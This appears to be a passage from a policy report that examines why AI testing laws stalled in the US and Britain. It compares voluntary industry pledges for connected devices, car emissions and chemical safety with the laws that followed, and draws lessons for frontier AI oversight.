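Party division explains much of the delay. Republicans have mostly wanted federal preemption of state laws in exchange for federal rules, and most Democrats have refused to give up those laws for rules they consider weak. The July FRONTIER Act was an attempt at a compromise. Its updated version leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte, its leading Republican, is no longer formally attached to it. The timing suggests that one change led to the other, though Trahan says she is still talking to him and neither has publicly said so.

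President Trump's opposition is another obstacle. He fears that regulation could make America lose its lead over China, and gave this as his reason for cancelling the May signing of his own executive order. Members of Congress who share his concern can oppose compulsory tests without any company asking them to.

Industry probably had the most influence in keeping the executive branch's own testing scheme light. In Congress, the companies disagreed, and the two that published the most detailed plans wanted some form of binding law. Their lobbying more clearly affects what such a law might contain, especially who could stop a model, than whether there is one.

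The bills also have little time left, because any that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. According to Hashim and colleagues, Democrats will control Congress from then on. That makes broad preemption less likely, but Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house.

### Britain's promised bill

Britain began testing frontier models before the United States did, and its government was also early to promise a law. Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won, the King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's plans for Parliament, mentioned legislation to place requirements on those developers but did not include a named AI bill.

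In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would legislate within a year. He wanted to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. The Guardian later reported that the planned bill was short and would have required companies to hand over large models for the institute to test. This would have written Britain's existing practice into law almost unchanged. It would also have set stricter rules than US state laws do about who tests the models.

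In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the new Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. That June the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year. Kyle now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright, after a long fight in Parliament over whether AI companies could train models on creative work without permission.

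Combining testing and copyright made the bill much harder to pass. Few people outside the industry objected to testing a handful of powerful models, but musicians, publishers and AI companies all had a lot to lose in the copyright dispute. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced his own bill to create an AI authority, but bills from individual members rarely become law without government support.

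The delay suited the developers, but the Guardian's reports describe ministers' own calculations, not a company's request to drop the bill. Companies can influence legislation without lobbying, because a government that wants their investment may avoid rules it expects them to dislike. Kyle signed agreements on wider cooperation with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July, while the bill was on hold.

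Ministers also had a practical reason to protect the voluntary scheme. The most important companies were American, and Britain is a small enough market that a developer could release a model there later, or not at all. Even without a law, the institute got much of what one was meant to secure, including early access to Mythos.

That success weakens the case for a law only while the companies keep cooperating. The institute could not require Google DeepMind to give it access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before the model's release, and in the summer of 2026 it still depended on developers' consent.

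## What happened to later rules when other industries volunteered first?

Britain's AI bill has stalled, but Britain has turned a voluntary technology scheme into law before, for internet-connected devices such as cameras and baby monitors. European carmakers and the American chemical industry also made voluntary promises about their conduct. All three cases are old enough to show whether companies kept their promises, and the British and European cases also show which parts of those promises later became law.

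### Britain's code for connected devices

In October 2018 the UK government published its *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security*, a set of 13 voluntary guidelines for makers of everyday objects that connect to the internet (the "internet of things", or IoT). The guidelines included banning default passwords, encrypting sensitive data and making personal data easy to delete.

Industry helped write the UK's code of practice for consumer IoT security. The person who wrote the first draft, and who describes the work in *A Code of Practice for Security in Consumer IoT Products and Services*, had earlier set up the product security function in Panasonic's mobile phone division. According to Lipner's *UK Releases Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security*, the industry group SAFECode contributed its guidance on secure software.

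By 2021 only three manufacturers had publicly pledged to follow the code, about 1.8% of those the government expected a law to affect, according to an impact assessment by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021). The UK government's *Pledges from industry to implement the Code of Practice for Consumer IoT* (2018) shows that one of the three, HP, promised only that its smart printers would follow the guidelines by 2021 "where possible".

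More companies followed parts of the code than pledged to follow it. The consumer group Which? examined 253 products between October 2019 and January 2021 and found default passwords in about 10% of them, so most makers were already avoiding the worst practice. But only four of the products came with clear information about how long the maker would provide security updates. In a separate survey of manufacturers worldwide, the share with a policy for receiving reports of security flaws rose slowly, from 13% in 2019 to 18.9% in 2020.

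Ministers began consulting on a law in May 2019, only seven months after publishing the code. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022, and the first binding requirements took effect on April 29, 2024.

### Which three guidelines became law, and why

*The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* regulations (2023) make parts of the code's first three guidelines binding.

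| Subject | Code, 2018 | Regulations, in force from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Unique to each device, with no universal factory default | Unique to each device or chosen by the user, and not easy to guess from a series such as "password1", "password2" |
| Reports of security flaws | A public contact point, and timely action on reports | A public contact point, and published times for acknowledging reports and giving progress updates |
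| Software updates | Secure and timely updates, and a published minimum support period with reasons | A published minimum support period, which the maker may not shorten later |

The law is more precise than the code on passwords but requires less on the other two subjects. A maker must say when it will reply to someone who reports a flaw, but the regulations set no deadline for fixing it. A maker must also publish how long it will supply updates, but it chooses the period, so even a few months would comply. California's SB 53 gives AI developers similar freedom over their safety frameworks, but the British rule is stricter in that a device maker cannot shorten a support period it has announced.

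The 2018 code had already put these three guidelines first because they would bring the largest security benefits in the short term. The National Cyber Security Centre later argued that the other ten would make little difference if nobody could report a flaw or tell whether a device still received updates. Officials also had in mind a 2016 attack in which malware called Mirai took over cameras and routers by trying common default passwords. About 100,000 infected devices knocked Twitter, Netflix and other sites offline.

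Enforcement was another reason for choosing the three requirements. In DCMS's *Consultation on the Government's regulatory proposals regarding consumer Internet of Things (IoT)* (2019), officials noted that these were easier to test because a product either meets them or does not. After feedback from industry and experts, they also concluded that making the whole code compulsory would heavily burden manufacturers, especially small ones. Industry therefore helped limit how many guidelines became law, but the choice of these three rested mainly on the security experts' advice.

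The government presented the three requirements as a beginning and said it intended to add more guidelines "in small steps". Several respondents to the consultation wanted all or more of the 13 guidelines to be compulsory from the start, and one warned of a "race to the bottom" in which companies would pursue only the compulsory three. Later amendments exempted motor vehicles and let makers comply by holding a Japanese or Singaporean security label, but the regulations still contain three requirements. The label arrangement is much like the one OpenAI sought when it asked California to accept its federal and European commitments. TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026) reports that officials were collecting businesses' views for a review of the regime in August 2026, so more changes are possible.

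### What device makers objected to

In 2019 the government preferred a compulsory label showing whether a product met the three requirements. A product that failed could have stayed on sale with a negative label. According to DCMS's *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things (IoT)* (2020), some respondents feared that shops would refuse to stock products with negative labels and that this would hold back innovation. Others objected that a label would leave consumers to protect themselves.

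Officials dropped the label and decided to ban the sale of products that failed. People who thought the label too harsh had therefore helped to defeat it, but the ban that replaced it was stricter. The 2021 impact assessment estimated the net benefit of a ban at about £6.8 billion over ten years, compared with £1.1 billion for a compulsory label and under £4 million for a voluntary one. These figures are rough because the estimate for the ban assumes that it would halve the relevant cybercrime. The estimate for the voluntary label was low regardless of that assumption, because officials expected only companies that already met the requirements to use the label.

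Computer makers did better, as the UK's final regulations exempt laptops, desktop computers and tablets without a mobile connection. In a 2020 survey, 62% of the 53 people who answered the question wanted the law to cover laptops. However, the most common written comment was that laptops differ from other smart products and that their makers would struggle to ensure every component complied. The UK government's *Government response to the call for views on consumer connected product cyber* (2021) accepted this argument and introduced the exemption. The exemption closely matches the objection, although the government's summary does not say which companies objected.

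Some respondents also complained that a fine of 4% of worldwide turnover would be excessive, but the 2022 act allows fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The government let manufacturers assess their own products, though several respondents had asked for independent checks. It planned to give ministers the power to require outside assessment of risky products, but did not intend to use that power at first.

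The consumer law does not cover connected devices that businesses use. techUK's *Government responses to the Call for Views on Enterprise Connected Device Security* (2026) reported in April that the government's proposals for these devices again include a voluntary code of practice.

### The carmakers' promise of 1998

European carmakers made a collective promise, whereas companies signed up to the British code individually. In 1998 the carmakers' association, ACEA, promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars sold in the EU to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter below the 1995 level. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised to reach the same level by 2009. The EU's own goal was 120 grams, but the European Commission accepted the offer and kept the option of legislating if the carmakers missed their target.

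The carmakers' voluntary commitment failed. The European Environment Agency put the average for new cars in 2008 at about 154 grams of CO2 per kilometre, so the industry had delivered roughly 70% of the promised cut. Carmakers blamed buyers' taste for bigger cars and safety rules that made cars heavier. Under a binding target, a company facing a fine would have had to find the savings elsewhere.

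Before the deadline arrived, the Commission had decided to legislate. Its environment commissioner, Stavros Dimas, wanted carmakers to reach 120 grams by 2012 through vehicle technology alone. German manufacturers, which sell many large and powerful cars, objected strongly, and Chancellor Angela Merkel backed them. In February 2007 the Commission settled on 130 grams from vehicle technology, with the other 10 to come from measures such as better tyres and biofuels. It published a full proposal that December, and the law, Regulation 443/2009, followed in April 2009.

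| | Commission's proposal, December 2007 | Regulation 443/2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 130 grams applies to | All new cars from 2012 | 65% of each maker's new cars in 2012, rising to all of them in 2015 |
| Fine per car for exceeding the target | €20 a gram in 2012, rising to €95 in 2015 | Until 2018, €5 for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each further gram |
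| Later target | None | 95 grams by 2020 |

ACEA had argued that 2012 left too little time to redesign cars and asked for 2015. In June 2008 Merkel and the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, backed a gradual introduction, and the final law did not apply in full until 2015. This is good evidence that the industry influenced the law, since its request was public and the dates match. The lower fines for missing the target by a small amount also helped carmakers. But the 95-gram target for 2020 made the law stricter than the proposal in the long run.

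Even after the lobbying, the regulation was stricter than the 1998 promise, and it worked better according to the official figures. The average for new cars fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years before the target applied in full. However, those figures came from laboratory tests, and some of the apparent progress came from carmakers getting better at the test. Cars used considerably more fuel on the road, and the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that the gap between test and road results grew from about 9% for cars sold in 2001 to about 40% for those sold in 2015.

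### Responsible Care: promises without sanctions

The American chemical industry's main association started the Responsible Care programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to commit to its principles and its codes on areas such as pollution, transport and plant safety. In its early years, the programme did not require outside certification.

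King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members became cleaner than other chemical companies. They used federal records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, weighted the chemicals by how harmful they are, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. This let them separate how dirty a company was when it joined from how fast it improved afterwards.

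Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join. Members improved no faster than non-members, and some results suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that companies could use the programme's good name while doing little, because nobody punished them for it. Other explanations remain possible, since companies chose whether to join. But *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to correct for that choice and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% on average between 1988 and 2001.

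The same two researchers found a much better result for accidents, which membership cut by roughly two-thirds. A likely reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. If so, a voluntary scheme works best on risks that would also harm the company.

The association later made its members obtain certification from outside auditors. Evidence from another programme suggests that outside audits can help. ISO 14001, an international standard for managing environmental effects, requires one for certification. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that certified American facilities complied with government pollution rules better than comparable facilities without certification. An ISO 14001 auditor checks a company's management system but does not limit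 its emissions, so even a fairly weak audit may be better than none. The audits Illinois will require of AI developers are similarly limited.

### Does volunteering reduce the demand for a law?

The economic models of forestalling assume that voluntary action can satisfy some of the people who would otherwise campaign for a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this assumption in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*. Their experiments measured how three groups that can press for environmental rules responded when companies adopted voluntary environmental programmes. The groups were American voters, activists recruited with the help of the conservation group Audubon, and government officials.

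Fairly modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The result for activists and officials matters most, because they know more about the subject than most voters and might have been expected to recognise a weak offer. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

That last finding fits what happened in Europe and Britain. The carmakers' associations covered nearly the whole market, and the EU went without a binding limit for a decade. Three of about 170 device makers pledged to follow the British code, which ministers could easily present as a failure. But two cases prove little, and the device consultation began before the final count of pledges, so that count can't have prompted it.

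The experiments measured public opinion, which is only one influence on whether a law passes. Two other studies, of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, found that announcing a change in corporate practice can instead increase public support for a law requiring it, depending on people's politics. The change may persuade some people that the problem is being dealt with, and others that it is serious enough to need a law.

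### What carries over to AI

The United States has only about five frontier AI developers, so the government can get nearly all of them to sign a promise in one afternoon, as the White House did in September 2026. If Malhotra and colleagues' result holds for AI, the Joint Commitment could reduce demand for a law much more than the British device code did. Having so few firms also makes it practical to inspect each one. Britain could hardly have inspected every maker of smart plugs, which helps explain why it relied on companies' own declarations, but that reason for relying on them is much weaker for AI.

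Britain took five and a half years to get from its code for devices to binding rules, and default passwords were still a problem by then. That delay may be too long for AI, which changes fast. The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in the White House commitments only three years after companies made them. Letting officials update the requirements without a new act could help. Britain did this for devices, but its ministers have so far added nothing to the original three requirements. The EU put a stricter target for cars and a date for meeting it in the law, so the change did not depend on a later minister's willingness to act. That approach is harder to copy for AI because nobody has a measure of a model's danger comparable to grams per kilometre for cars.

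In all three industries, outsiders could find out that companies were falling short. The consumer group Which? could buy a camera and try its password, and the EU published average car emissions every year. American law made chemical plants report their toxic releases whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. Most results of pre-release AI tests stay private, so a voluntary AI scheme could fail for years without producing the kind of evidence that led to laws on cars and devices. But publishing results could create the same problem as with carmakers, because developers might train their models to do well on known tests.

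CAISI and UK AISI need a company's consent to examine an unreleased model, so a government that proposes a strict law risks losing access while the bill is still in Parliament or Congress. Car and device regulators had no comparable reason to keep companies happy. A British official who wants to examine a doorbell, for example, can buy one. The EU's AI Office faces less of this risk because it can demand access to a model.

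Waiting to see whether companies keep their promises could also be riskier with AI. When carmakers missed their target, Europe could tighten the rules the following year, but an attack might be the first sign that an AI company had broken a promise about biological weapons.
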